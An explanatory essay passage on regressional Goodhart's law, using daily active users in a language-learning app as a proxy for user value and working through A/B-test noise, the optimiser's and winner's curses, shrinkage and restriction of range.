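# Regressional Goodhart: how a loosely correlated proxy such as daily active users parts from the goal under strong optimisation

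## Proxies, goals and daily active users

Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall that appears when someone chooses options by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for their goal. An option with a very high score usually scores well partly because it serves the goal and partly because of other factors that affect the proxy, so it delivers less than someone would expect from its score. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy in the 1970s and became a general warning about targets. In mild cases, anyone with the right data can calculate the shortfall beforehand. In others, raising the proxy further gains nothing more or does harm.

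An imaginary team builds an app for learning languages. The team's goal is the lasting value that the app gives its users, which the team cannot measure from one day to the next. Finding out whether a learner's Spanish has improved takes months and a proficiency test, and finding out whether the Spanish did the learner any good takes even longer. The number of people who opened the app on Monday, though, is ready on Tuesday morning, so the team compares designs by that number and keeps the ones that raise it. The number is now the team's proxy, the measurable quantity that they optimise in place of the goal. Much of the optimising consists of sending notifications, because a reminder on a lock screen takes almost no effort to send and can get people to open the app.

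### What DAU counts, and why firms use it

Daily active users (DAU) is the number of distinct people who open or use a product on a given day, so someone who opens an app twelve times that day counts once. Firms differ in what they count as use. Snap's *2025 Annual Report* defines a daily active user of its messaging app, Snapchat, as a registered and logged-in user who visits at least once in a defined 24-hour period. Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) counts unique users who "engage with" the company's language-learning app or the learning section of its website each calendar day. Both companies report the average of the daily counts over a quarter. Snap warns that the industry has no uniform standard, so comparing two firms' figures may mislead.

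A count of daily active users doesn't measure why people came or whether they were glad afterwards. If any visit counts, someone who finishes a lesson the night before a trip to Madrid adds one to the total, and so does someone who opens the app to clear a red badge and closes it four seconds later. More detailed measures of habit have much the same gap. According to Duolingo's annual report (*Form 10-K*), about 15 million of its daily users at the end of 2025 had completed a lesson every day for at least a year. That regularity is impressive, but it doesn't show how much Spanish those people can speak.

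Firms still have good reasons to use DAU. It is quick and easy to measure, and it gives every team in a company the same number to work with. Investors follow it because it is closely tied to revenue. Snap, for example, divides quarterly revenue by average DAU to get its average revenue per user, so if revenue per user holds steady, a tenth more daily users means a tenth more revenue. In guidance printed in the Federal Register (2020), the US Securities and Exchange Commission lists daily and monthly active users among the metrics covered. It expects a company that reports such a metric to define it, explain why it is useful to investors, and describe how managers use it.

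Duolingo averaged 52.7 million daily active users (DAU) in the last quarter of 2025 and wants 100 million in 2028. It had been raising its sales per user by adding small amounts of friction, such as more advertising and more prompts to subscribe, but came to believe that the friction was slowing DAU growth. For 2026 it therefore chose to give up more than $50 million in bookings (its measure of sales) to make the free version more pleasant. DAU was useful here as the longer-term of the two proxies, because it discouraged the company from squeezing users for revenue. But the company's stated mission is to develop the best education in the world, and a hundred million people could open its app every day without getting that education. Determining how closely daily use tracks value to users requires evidence beyond the definition of DAU.

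### Goodhart's law

Central banks in the early 1970s had much the same problem as the app team. They wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they chose an intermediate target that they might be able to control: monetary aggregates, which measure the amount of money in an economy. The link looked sound at first. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts how, in 1970, the British economist Charles Goodhart, working with Andrew Crockett, found quite a stable relationship between money and the movements of output and prices.

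In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, Goodhart recalls that each country tended to choose whichever aggregate had the steadiest record up to that date, and that by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdown, but Goodhart was struck that it seemed worst for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets.

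Goodhart wrote in a paper for a 1975 conference hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." A bibliography from the bank credits the paper with the first reference to the law. Goodhart later described the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

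Neither sentence gives a mechanism. In the monetary case, Goodhart points to changes in behaviour. People under a control have an incentive to adjust to it, and the authorities who set a target have an incentive to look as if they have met it. A proxy can mislead even when nobody changes their behaviour. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. The regressional one is the simplest, and the other three involve extreme conditions, mistaken causes and people who game the measure. In MIRI's *New paper*, which announced a longer treatment written with David Manheim, Garrabrant says that in the regressional kind, anyone who selects by a proxy selects both for the goal itself and for "the difference between the proxy and the goal."

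Garrabrant uses basketball as an example. Height helps, but the best player at the time was six foot three, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. Nobody in the example lies about their height or changes how they play. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), regressional Goodhart requires only that the proxy and the goal be less than perfectly correlated, which is true of almost every proxy used in practice.

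### The model

The team scores its ideas with A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product and compare the results. Suppose the team draws a million users from a much larger base, leaves 500,000 on the present version and gives the other 500,000 an evening reminder. On the day of the comparison, 200,000 people in the first group open the app, against 201,000 in the second. Because chance alone decided who got the reminder, the extra 1,000 people are an estimate of its treatment effect, the change in a measure that a product change causes. The estimated effect is 2,000 more people a day per million users. Duolingo runs hundreds of tests on new features each quarter, some on details as small as the colour of a button.

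One line of algebra relates such a score to what the team wants:

U = V + X

U is the proxy, here the change in DAU. V is the goal, here the change in lasting value to users. X is the error, U − V. U and V must be on the same scale, but value has no natural unit, so V is expressed as the number of ordinary daily users who would together get that much value from the app. If the reminder raises DAU by 2,000 per million but adds only as much value as 800 ordinary users get, then U is 2,000, V is 800 and X is 1,200. The error can also be negative. A grammar explanation so clear that learners no longer need to return to reread it might have a V of 800 and a U of −500, making X −1,300, and a team that judged changes by DAU would reject it.

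Across many product changes these quantities vary, and three statistical terms describe how.

The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. Suppose the measured effects of the team's past changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 5,000 users per million. The normal distribution is the symmetrical bell-shaped curve that often arises when many small independent influences add up. If the effects follow it, about 68% of changes move DAU by less than 5,000 in either direction, and about 95% by less than 10,000. Only roughly one change in 740 raises DAU by more than 15,000, and one in 32,000 by more than 20,000.

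Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the correlation between DAU and value were 1, a team could work out a change's value exactly from its effect on DAU, while at 0 a straight-line forecast would be useless. Suppose V and X are independent, with standard deviations of 3,000 and 4,000. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of U = V + X is √(3,000² + 4,000²) = 5,000. The correlation between U and V is then 3,000 / 5,000, or 0.6, which makes DAU a useful but far from perfect guide to value.

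It also matters whether the team gets a high U by selection or by intervention. Selection means choosing among existing options by their proxy score without changing them, as when the team writes thirty versions of the evening reminder and keeps the one with the highest DAU. Intervention means acting on the world to raise the proxy, which can change how the proxy relates to the goal. If the team goes from one reminder a day to six, people who used to open the app because they wanted a lesson may start opening it to clear their screens, and a daily open would then be weaker evidence that someone wanted a lesson. Real projects mix the two, since sending any version of the reminder is itself an intervention, but selection alone is enough to produce the regressional effect.

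When the team pushes U very high, V might keep rising more slowly than U, level off so that all further gains in DAU are error, or fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats a measure as the sum of a goal and a discrepancy, and finds that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. The Goodhart effect stays weak if discrepancies are normally distributed, but if extreme ones are frequent enough, the goal can fall as the measure rises, at least among the top scores.

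### Two gaps

X is really made of two things, and product teams often run them together.

One gap is between the measured change in DAU and the true change. In the reminder test, which had 500,000 people in each group, 1,000 more people opened the app in one group than in the other, or 2,000 per million. Some difference would have appeared even if the reminder did nothing, because random groups differ in how keen their users are. For groups of that size, chance gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 1,000 users per million, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 4,000 per million. More data narrows this gap, because the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users. Two million people in each group would halve it.

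Some measurement faults do not average out. Snap may fail to count people who use Snapchat without an internet connection, because the data on their visit arrives too late, and a larger sample would miss them at the same rate. This is a fault in measuring DAU, and engineers can fix it by improving the counting method. When Snap refined its counting in early 2025, its reported DAU rose by less than 1%.

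The other gap is between the true change in DAU and the value to users. Suppose the team knew for certain that the reminder brings in 2,000 more people per million. Perhaps 600 of them did a lesson they were glad to have done and 1,400 swiped away a nuisance, or perhaps it was the other way round. DAU rises by the same amount in both cases, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't show which is true. The team would need other information, such as what people learned or what they say about the reminder afterwards.

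The two gaps are easy to confuse because, in both cases, a change does well in the test and then does less good than hoped. The usual safeguard, a check for statistical significance, addresses only the first gap, because it tests whether chance alone could easily have produced the measured difference. A reminder can pass this check by a wide margin and still be worthless to the people who receive it.

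In the earlier example, X had a standard deviation of 4,000 users per million. If sampling noise accounts for 1,000 of that, the mismatch between DAU and value accounts for about 3,900 (the squares add, as before). If the team ran tests so large that the noise vanished, the correlation between the proxy and the goal would rise from 0.60 to 0.61. These numbers are invented, and a small firm with tiny tests would gain more from adding users to its tests. But this team could not raise the correlation above 0.61 without changing what it measures, however much A/B testing it did on DAU.

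## Why the best-scoring option disappoints

Suppose a change to the language app raises DAU by 10,000 users per million in its A/B test. The measured effects of the team's changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 5,000, so only about one change in 44 does that well. The team should still expect less than 10,000 users' worth of value from it.

As before, the value V has a standard deviation of 3,000 and the error X one of 4,000. A change could score 10,000 on value alone, but only about one in 2,300 has that much value. It could also be worthless and owe its whole score to luck and mismatch, but only about one change in 160 has an error that large. A fairly large value combined with a fairly large error is much more likely than either extreme. The error is usually the larger part, because errors vary more than values do.

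### The formula

If V and X are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, then:

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The left-hand side is the average value of all the changes that score exactly u. Var is variance, the square of the standard deviation, and the fraction on the right is the goal's share of the total variance. For this team it is 9 million / (9 million + 16 million), or 0.36. A change that scores 10,000 is therefore worth 3,600 on average, and the other 6,400 is error.

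The proof uses covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. A quantity's covariance with itself is its variance, and independent quantities have zero covariance. Here k denotes the fraction.

1. Work out how value moves with the score. Since U = V + X, Cov(V, U) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X). The last term is zero because V and X are independent, which leaves Var(V).
2. Split the value into k times the score and a remainder: V = kU + R.
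3. Check whether the remainder moves with the score. Cov(R, U) = Cov(V, U) − k · Var(U) = Var(V) − k · (Var(V) + Var(X)). This is zero, because k is Var(V) divided by exactly that sum.
4. R and U are both weighted sums of the same two independent normal quantities. For sums of that kind, zero covariance guarantees full independence, so R averages zero at every score, just as it does overall.
5. Take the average of V = kU + R over all the changes that score u. The remainder drops out, leaving ku.

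Only the step from zero covariance to independence requires the normal distribution. If the errors aren't normally distributed, the discount may be a different fraction at different scores.

Individual changes vary a lot around the average. R has a standard deviation of 2,400 here, so about 95% of the changes that score 10,000 have a value between −1,100 and 8,300. About one in 15 of these high-scoring changes does users more harm than good.

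Under the formula, expected value rises steadily with the score, so if the team has nothing else to go on, it should prefer a change that scores 10,000 to one that scores 5,000. But it would be wrong to expect the full 10,000. The average shortfall grows with the score, from 3,200 for a score of 5,000 to 9,600 for a score of 15,000.

### Regression to the mean

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Francis Galton described it in the 1880s, after noticing that the children of unusually tall parents were also tall on average, but less so. For the app, a score of 10,000 is two standard deviations above the average score, while the expected value of 3,600 is 1.2 standard deviations above the average value. The ratio of 1.2 to 2, which is 0.6, is the correlation between U and V. Whenever that correlation is below 1, the expected value is fewer standard deviations from its average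 than the score is from its own.

The same effect applies at the bottom of the list. A change that scores −10,000 has an expected value of −3,600, so the team's worst-scoring changes are usually less bad than they look. In both cases the score was a poor guide from the start, so it can differ from the true value even if nothing happens to the change after its test.

The job-training programme JOBSTART may be an example. Researchers tested it in 13 US cities in the 1980s. It did little in 12 of them, but in San Jose participants later earned about $6,500 a year more than their peers. The US Department of Labor tried the programme in another 12 cities in the 1990s, without the same success. MIT's *How to avoid a "winner's curse" for social programs* (2024) suggests that selection could explain the weaker results. The best of 13 results is likely to be lucky, although San Jose might also have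 done something that the later sites failed to copy.

### The optimiser's curse

Anyone who picks the best-scoring of many options will almost certainly get a high score, and so a large expected shortfall. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that a decision-maker who takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero.

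EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example in which three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and picks the highest estimate. That estimate is negative only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. On average it is 0.85, so the analyst expects 0.85 and gets nothing. The disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30, it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

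The curse is weaker when options differ in true value, as they usually do, because the best option can win without much luck. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart. The disappointment figures they first published were too low, and they replaced them in a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Distances and disappointments in the table are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

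| Distance between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The correction attributes the mistake to an error in the simulation model. The wrong figures match the gap between the winner's estimate and the true value of the best option. That estimate should be compared with the true value of the option the analyst chose, which is sometimes a worse one. At a distance of 1, the analyst picks the best option almost three times in four but still overestimates the winner by more than half a standard deviation.

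The best-scoring option can disappoint even when the estimates are unbiased. An estimate is unbiased if repeated estimates of the same option would average out to its true value. But a decision-maker has to infer the true value from the estimate, and very high estimates are more often too high than too low.

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, and *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 article on competitive bidding from the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*. Suppose several oil companies bid for a field that would be worth the same to any of them, and each makes its own estimate of the oil. The company with the most optimistic estimate tends to bid the most, win and overpay. In an auction for a building contract, the lowest bidder wins and is likely to have underestimated the costs. The statistician Andrew Gelman, replying to a reader in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), agrees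 that the two curses have a similar mathematical structure. The main difference is that an auction selects among many people's estimates of one thing, while an optimiser selects among their own estimates of many things.

### Shrinkage and the choice of prior

A sensible bidder offers less than their estimate. Smith and Winkler propose a similar remedy for the optimiser, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The decision-maker first writes down a prior, a probability distribution for how much options of this kind are really worth. They then describe how noisy the estimates are, use Bayes' rule to combine the estimates with the prior, and rank the options by the average value this gives for each.

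If everything is normally distributed and the prior averages zero, this means multiplying each estimate by k, with the variance of the true values in place of Var(V) and the variance of the estimation noise in place of Var(X). Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It moves each estimate towards the average, and moves noisier estimates further. If the prior is right, the winner's shrunken estimate is correct on average and needs no further correction for having been picked as the winner, because the calculation already accounts for the fact that high estimates tend to be lucky.

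Shrinkage changes what the decision-maker expects from each option, but it can change their ranking only if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the true effects of the app's notifications on DAU have a standard deviation of 0.1%. One design scores +0.30% in a small test whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.2%. Another scores +0.15% in a larger test, where the noise is only 0.05%. The first estimate shrinks by four-fifths, to 0.06%, and the second by one-fifth, to 0.12%, so the team should launch the second design despite its lower score.

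The weak point of this correction is the choice of prior. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the +0.30% result would shrink only to 0.15%, while a standard deviation of 0.05% would shrink it to less than 0.02%. One test can't show which standard deviation is right, and a reader of Muehlhauser's essay objected that it wasn't obvious what prior to use for such decisions.

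I think the objection is strongest for one-off decisions. A firm with hundreds of past tests can estimate the prior from them, a method called empirical Bayes. The variance of the measured effects is the variance of the true effects plus that of the noise. The firm knows roughly how noisy its tests are, so it can subtract the noise variance to estimate how much the true effects vary.

Experimenters must still judge whether the past is a fair guide. *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls the prior the main challenge for Bayesian methods, and reports that experimenters sometimes doubt whether old experiments can represent the new feature they are testing.

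Simulations give some idea of how wrong a prior can be before it does damage. Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, simulated tests with the noise levels of real ones at Amazon and varied the spread of the true effects. Shrinkage reduced the bias unless the company assumed less than a quarter of the actual variance of the true effects. The shape of the prior also matters. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, found in simulations at Meta that a normal prior did worse than no correction when very large true effects were common enough.

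### The winner's curse in A/B tests

Product teams often launch every change that passes a threshold, then add up the measured effects to show what a year's work achieved. Suppose a team tests 100 changes that do nothing, with noise of 0.2% of DAU, and launches any that score above 0.33%. About five will pass by chance, with an average score of 0.41%. The team will report a total gain of about 2%, although the true gain is zero.

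Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, worked on this problem of totals at Airbnb. For a test with true effect μ, noise σ and launch threshold K, the average amount of false gain that the test adds to the total is:

σ · φ((K − μ) / σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The amount is greatest when the true effect is at the threshold, where luck has the most influence on the launch decision. In the example it is about 0.02% per test, or the whole 2% over 100 tests. Because μ is unknown, the correction uses the measured effect instead and is only approximate. Deng and colleagues explain that it applies to the total for a group of tests and can't correct the estimate for any one of them.

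Deng and colleagues showed the bias in individual results by randomly splitting the users in each of one product team's 1,026 experiments into two halves, as if the team had run every experiment twice. They selected the 168 experiments whose first half gave a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than a tenth of the time. The second halves played no part in the selection, so they gave unbiased estimates. Positive effects in the first half tended to be smaller in the second, and negative effects less negative. The bias was worse in the smaller experiments, those with fewer than twenty million users.

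A firm can also use the split halves to fit a model that predicts the second half's result from the first half's, then use that model to discount the results of new winners. *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting* (Coey and Cunningham, 2019) reports that, in tests, a method based on such splitting had a mean squared prediction error 44% lower than that of the raw estimates.

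Kessler applied normal shrinkage to A/B tests that Amazon ran in 2023, and treated every test that met a standard criterion on an engagement metric as launched. The corrected total effect was 41% of the raw total, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 43%. The correction also changed which teams looked most productive. Among the 12 product groups, one group's share of the total fell by about half and another's rose by around 40%. A company that set budgets by the raw totals would have rewarded some groups for noisy tests. Kessler's corrected total depends on the prior, and there were no replications to check it against.

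Mudd and colleagues compared the original estimates from 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples with the repeat results. Ordinary shrinkage, with one prior for all the experiments, reduced the average absolute error by 12%. It shrank the estimates for some real winners too much, and a version that shrinks very large effects less reduced the error by 21%. These gains are modest, but the repeat results are also noisy, so even a perfect method would have shown some error.

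All of these corrections concern the metric in the test. If that is DAU, the gap between DAU and value remains.

### A hundred notification designs

Suppose the app team writes 100 designs for its evening notification, tests them all and launches the one with the highest DAU. The designs' true effects on DAU average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1%. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2%, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.224%.

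The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.224%, so the winning design shows a gain of about 2.5 × 0.224%, or 0.56%. True effects account for only a fifth of the variance in the measured effects, since 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2. On average, then, about 0.11 percentage points of the winner's gain are real, and the remaining 0.45 are luck.

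The team has also probably missed the best design, whose true effect on DAU is about +0.25%, compared with +0.11% for the one it chose. Decision theorists call this loss of 0.14% of DAU regret, and *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes it from the overestimate of the winner. Shrinkage would correct the team's forecast from 0.56% to 0.11%, but it wouldn't reduce the regret, because all 100 tests are equally noisy and the same design would still come first.

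Now suppose that the designs' true effects on DAU have a correlation of 0.5 with their value to users. The winner's true DAU effect of 0.11% is about 1.12 standard deviations above average, so its expected value to users is half that, or 0.56 standard deviations above average. (The match with the measured gain of 0.56% is a coincidence.) The most valuable of the 100 designs is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the team can expect less than a quarter of the improvement that was available.

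Larger tests would help, up to a point.

| Users per design | Noise | Winner's measured effect on DAU | Winner's true effect on DAU | Winner's value, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.20% | 0.56% | 0.11% | 0.56 |
| 4 times as many | 0.10% | 0.35% | 0.18% | 0.89 |
| 16 times as many | 0.05% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 1.12 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.25 |

As the tests grow, the winner's measured effect falls and its true effect rises, until the two meet at 0.25%. There is then no disappointment about DAU and no regret. But the winner's value rises no further than 1.25 standard deviations, half of the 2.5 that the most valuable design offers. With unlimited users, the team would be certain to find the design that raises DAU the most, but that is usually not the design that does users the most good.

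Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, a paper from Netflix, derive the same limit for a simpler rule, which launches any change whose measured effect on the proxy is positive. If the effects are normal and average zero, the expected gain in the goal is proportional to:

C / √(S² + N²)

C is the covariance between the true effects on the proxy and on the goal, S is the standard deviation of the true effects on the proxy, and N is the standard deviation of the noise. Adding users to a test reduces only N. Once N is close to zero, the gain depends on how strongly the true effects on the proxy and the goal are correlated, and on how much the effects on the goal vary from change to change. Running more tests of the same size doesn't remove the winner's curse. Chou and colleagues point out that it shrinks as the number of users in each test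 grows, so a longer record of small tests makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

The number of users also limits the test. If 40% of the app's users open it on a given day, keeping the noise to 0.2% requires about 375,000 users per design, or 37.5 million for all 100. A test with sixteen times as many users would need 600 million people, and the winning design would still have less than half the value of the best one.

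## Why the highest proxy and the highest goal are different cases

When a proxy and a goal are only loosely correlated, as they are for the notification designs, different options tend to score highest on each. Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) describes this effect at the tails, or far ends, of a distribution. For example, the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves are very good, but they weren't the best players of their time.

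One possible reason is that too much of the proxy can harm the goal. A player who practises their serve all day, for example, may neglect the rest of their game. Lewis expects such hidden trade-offs to be common, but the pattern appears in so many pairs of variables that it would be strange if every pair had one. The pattern also occurs without any trade-off.

### The ellipse and the other causes

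Lewis first explains this with a scatter plot. In the DAU case, each point is a product change, with its effect on DAU on the horizontal axis and its value to users on the vertical axis. If the two are correlated, the points form roughly a tilted ellipse, which is narrower when the correlation is stronger. An ellipse has no corner where both variables peak, so the point furthest to the right, which has the highest DAU, is different from the point furthest up, which has the highest value.

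For normal variables, the gap has an exact size. Measure both variables in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. An ellipse that reaches 4 on the proxy does so at a height of 4ρ on the goal, which is only 2 if the correlation is 0.5. (Lewis calls the 0.5 in this example an R-square, but the arithmetic is right for the correlation itself.)

Commenters on the essay objected that the ellipse restates the fact without explaining it. Correlated normal data form an ellipse, so saying that the cloud has no corner is another way of saying that the extremes differ. The picture also doesn't explain why real data should have that shape. The objection seems right, although the picture is still a good way to remember the result.

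Lewis's other account does give a reason. Suppose wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, each measured in standard deviations above average, and the two traits are independent and normally distributed. Ten people score 4 in intelligence, and about 500 score 3. The ten should be about average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of them will score only about 1.5, for a wealth of about 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will score about 3, for a wealth of about 6. The ten are still richer on average, by a full point, but the richest person probably comes from the larger group.

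In that example the proxy, intelligence, is one of several causes of the goal, whereas in the app the goal, value to users, is one of several causes of the proxy, DAU, along with habit and red badges. The result is the same whichever way the causation runs, because an option with an extreme score on one variable is rarely extreme on everything else that affects the other.

### What the top 1% delivers

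If the team keeps the top 1% of a large number of options by a normally distributed proxy, those options average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 2.67ρ on the goal, where ρ is the correlation between the two. The average on the goal is therefore 2.40 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.33 at 0.5. The top 1% by the goal itself would average 2.67, so selecting by the proxy loses a tenth of the possible improvement at a correlation of 0.9 and half at 0.5.

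The two groups also overlap less as the selection gets stricter. At a correlation of 0.5, about 32% of the top tenth by proxy are also in the top tenth by goal. For the top 1% the overlap is 13%, and for the top 0.1% it is 5%. *Multivariate extreme value theory* (2024) shows more generally that for normal variables with any correlation below 1, the overlap shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. A larger pool of options therefore doesn't make the top option by proxy more likely to be the top option by goal. The 5% overlap for the top 0.1% is still far greater than the 0.1% expected by chance.

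The table shows how the goal's value and its correlation with the proxy change as the team keeps fewer options. Averages are in standard deviations of the goal.

| Options kept, by proxy | Average goal (ρ = 0.9) | Correlation among those kept (ρ = 0.9) | Average goal (ρ = 0.5) | Correlation among those kept (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
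| Top 10% | 1.58 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 2.40 | 0.54 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.03 | 0.47 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Top one in a million | 4.45 | 0.36 | 2.47 | 0.11 |

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* measures Goodhart's law by the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers, and proves that with normal errors this correlation goes to zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. In that case, stricter selection keeps raising the average goal at every level, even when the correlation is close to zero.

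### Restriction of range

The correlation falls because the scores of the selected options are close together. Statisticians call this restriction of range. With both variables in standard deviations, the goal is ρ times the proxy plus a remainder that is independent of the proxy and has a variance of 1 − ρ². Selecting the top 1% reduces the standard deviation of the proxy scores from 1 to about 0.31. It leaves the remainder as it was. If s is the standard deviation of the selected scores, the correlation among them is:

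ρs / √(ρ²s² + 1 − ρ²)

When the correlation across all options is 0.9, differences in the proxy among the selected options account for a standard deviation of only 0.9 × 0.31, or 0.28, in the goal. The part of the goal that the proxy doesn't predict still has a standard deviation of 0.44, so the correlation among the selected options falls to 0.54. The slope, which is the average rise in the goal for each extra unit of the proxy, is still 0.9.

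The correlation also weakens away from the tails. One of Lewis's commenters pointed out that covering both ends of a scatter plot and leaving a narrow band in the middle has the same effect. For normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, the correlation is about 0.15 among options between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the proxy, compared with 0.65 in the top tenth. It is much lower in the middle because scores there are packed more tightly.

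*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics book, uses data from 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. The correlation between their SAT and ACT scores is 0.66 for the whole group and 0.43 for those who scored above 1200 on the SAT. The second figure comes from a subset of the same scores, so the drop can't come from a change in the tests or in anyone's behaviour.

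Outcomes are rarely available for people who failed a selection test, because they usually aren't admitted. *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range* (Wiberg and Sundström, 2009) uses data from a Swedish trial that let learners take the practical driving test even if they had failed the theory test. Among all 2,254 learners, the correlation between theory scores and faults in practical driving was −0.28, so people who knew more theory tended to drive better. Among the 1,535 who had passed the theory test, it was only −0.12. Wiberg and Sundström also describe an older case in which the US Air Force admitted everyone who sat its selection test. The test's correlation with later performance on the course was 0.64 for the full group, but 0.18 for those the Air Force would normally have admitted.

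Someone who saw only the 0.18 might have scrapped a useful test. The psychologist Cyril Burt called this way of judging an examination a "time-honoured fallacy", as Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) recall in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*. A study of astronomers who had won competitive fellowships made a similar argument about the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. It found that their physics GRE scores varied widely and concluded that there was no evidence the test could predict success. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated students whose performance depended on a test score, a second trait and chance. Many successful students had low scores, and selection weakened the correlation between score and performance even when the admissions committee weighed both traits correctly.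 The simulation doesn't prove that the GRE is a good test, but it shows that successful people's scores alone can't prove it is a bad one.

The app team could make the same mistake of reading a weaker correlation among top scorers as drift, a change in how much of the goal a given rise in the proxy brings. Across all its product changes, the correlation between DAU and value is 0.6, and each extra user on the score brings an average of 0.36 users' worth of value. If the team later studies only the top 1% of changes, restriction of range lowers the correlation to 0.23 even if the slope is still 0.36. The weaker correlation isn't evidence of drift by itself, so the team would do better to compare slopes.

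The team can also correct the correlation for the narrower range. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the standard formula:

r(all) = r(S/s) / √(1 − r² + r²S²/s²)

Here r is the correlation in the selected group, s is the standard deviation of its proxy scores, and S is the standard deviation of all the scores. For the app, s is about 1,560 and S is 5,000, and the formula turns 0.23 back into 0.60. The formula assumes that the slope and the spread of the remainder are the same in the selected group as in the rest. If the corrected figure were well below 0.60, the team would have reason to suspect that one of these differs in the selected group. In the Swedish driving data, the formula turned −0.12 into −0.24, close to the −0.28 for the full group.

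Selecting for a high total can create a negative correlation between its parts. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated applicants with two unrelated scores and admitted the top fifth by total score. Among those admitted, the correlation between the scores was −0.71, since anyone with a low score on one needed a high score on the other. DAU is also a total, the sum of value and error. Among the top 1% of the app's changes by DAU, value and error have a correlation of about −0.81, although they are independent across all the changes. A team that studied only its biggest successes might conclude that valuable features reduce error.

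Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on exceptional performers in fields such as science, music, sport and chess in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*. Fortune (2026) reports that the analysis covered 34,000 high achievers and found a negative correlation between early and peak performance among the very best adults. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* warns that a negative correlation in an elite-only sample doesn't support the conclusion that early success does harm. In the normal model, choosing people only by their adult performance would weaken a positive correlation but not reverse it, so restriction of range alone doesn't explain the result. Choosing them by a mixture of early and adult achievement could explain it.

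### Why the top scorer is still the best choice

The highest-scoring option probably isn't the most valuable one, but the team doesn't know which option is. Expected value rises with the score, so the highest-scoring option is still the best bet if DAU is the team's only information. Lewis makes the same point about basketball, where a stranger who is 6'11" is a better bet than one who is 6'4".

For normal variables, the expected goal value of the option at any proxy rank is ρ times the expected proxy score at that rank, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), a computer science paper, gives this rule for options sorted by one variable and judged by another, and credits it to David and Galambos. Among the team's 100 notification designs, tested without noise, the winner's expected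 value is 1.25 standard deviations above average, and the runner-up's is 1.07. The winner is the better choice, but it is more valuable than the runner-up only about 56% of the time.

The argument therefore gives little reason to stop looking for other evidence. If the team could measure value directly for the top five designs and launch the best of them, the expected value of the launched design would rise from 1.25 to about 2.0. Lewis similarly argues that donors should be less sure that their first choice of charity is the best, and that it may make sense to spread donations sooner as the top charity's extra benefit per pound falls.

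The case for the top scorer depends on three premises.

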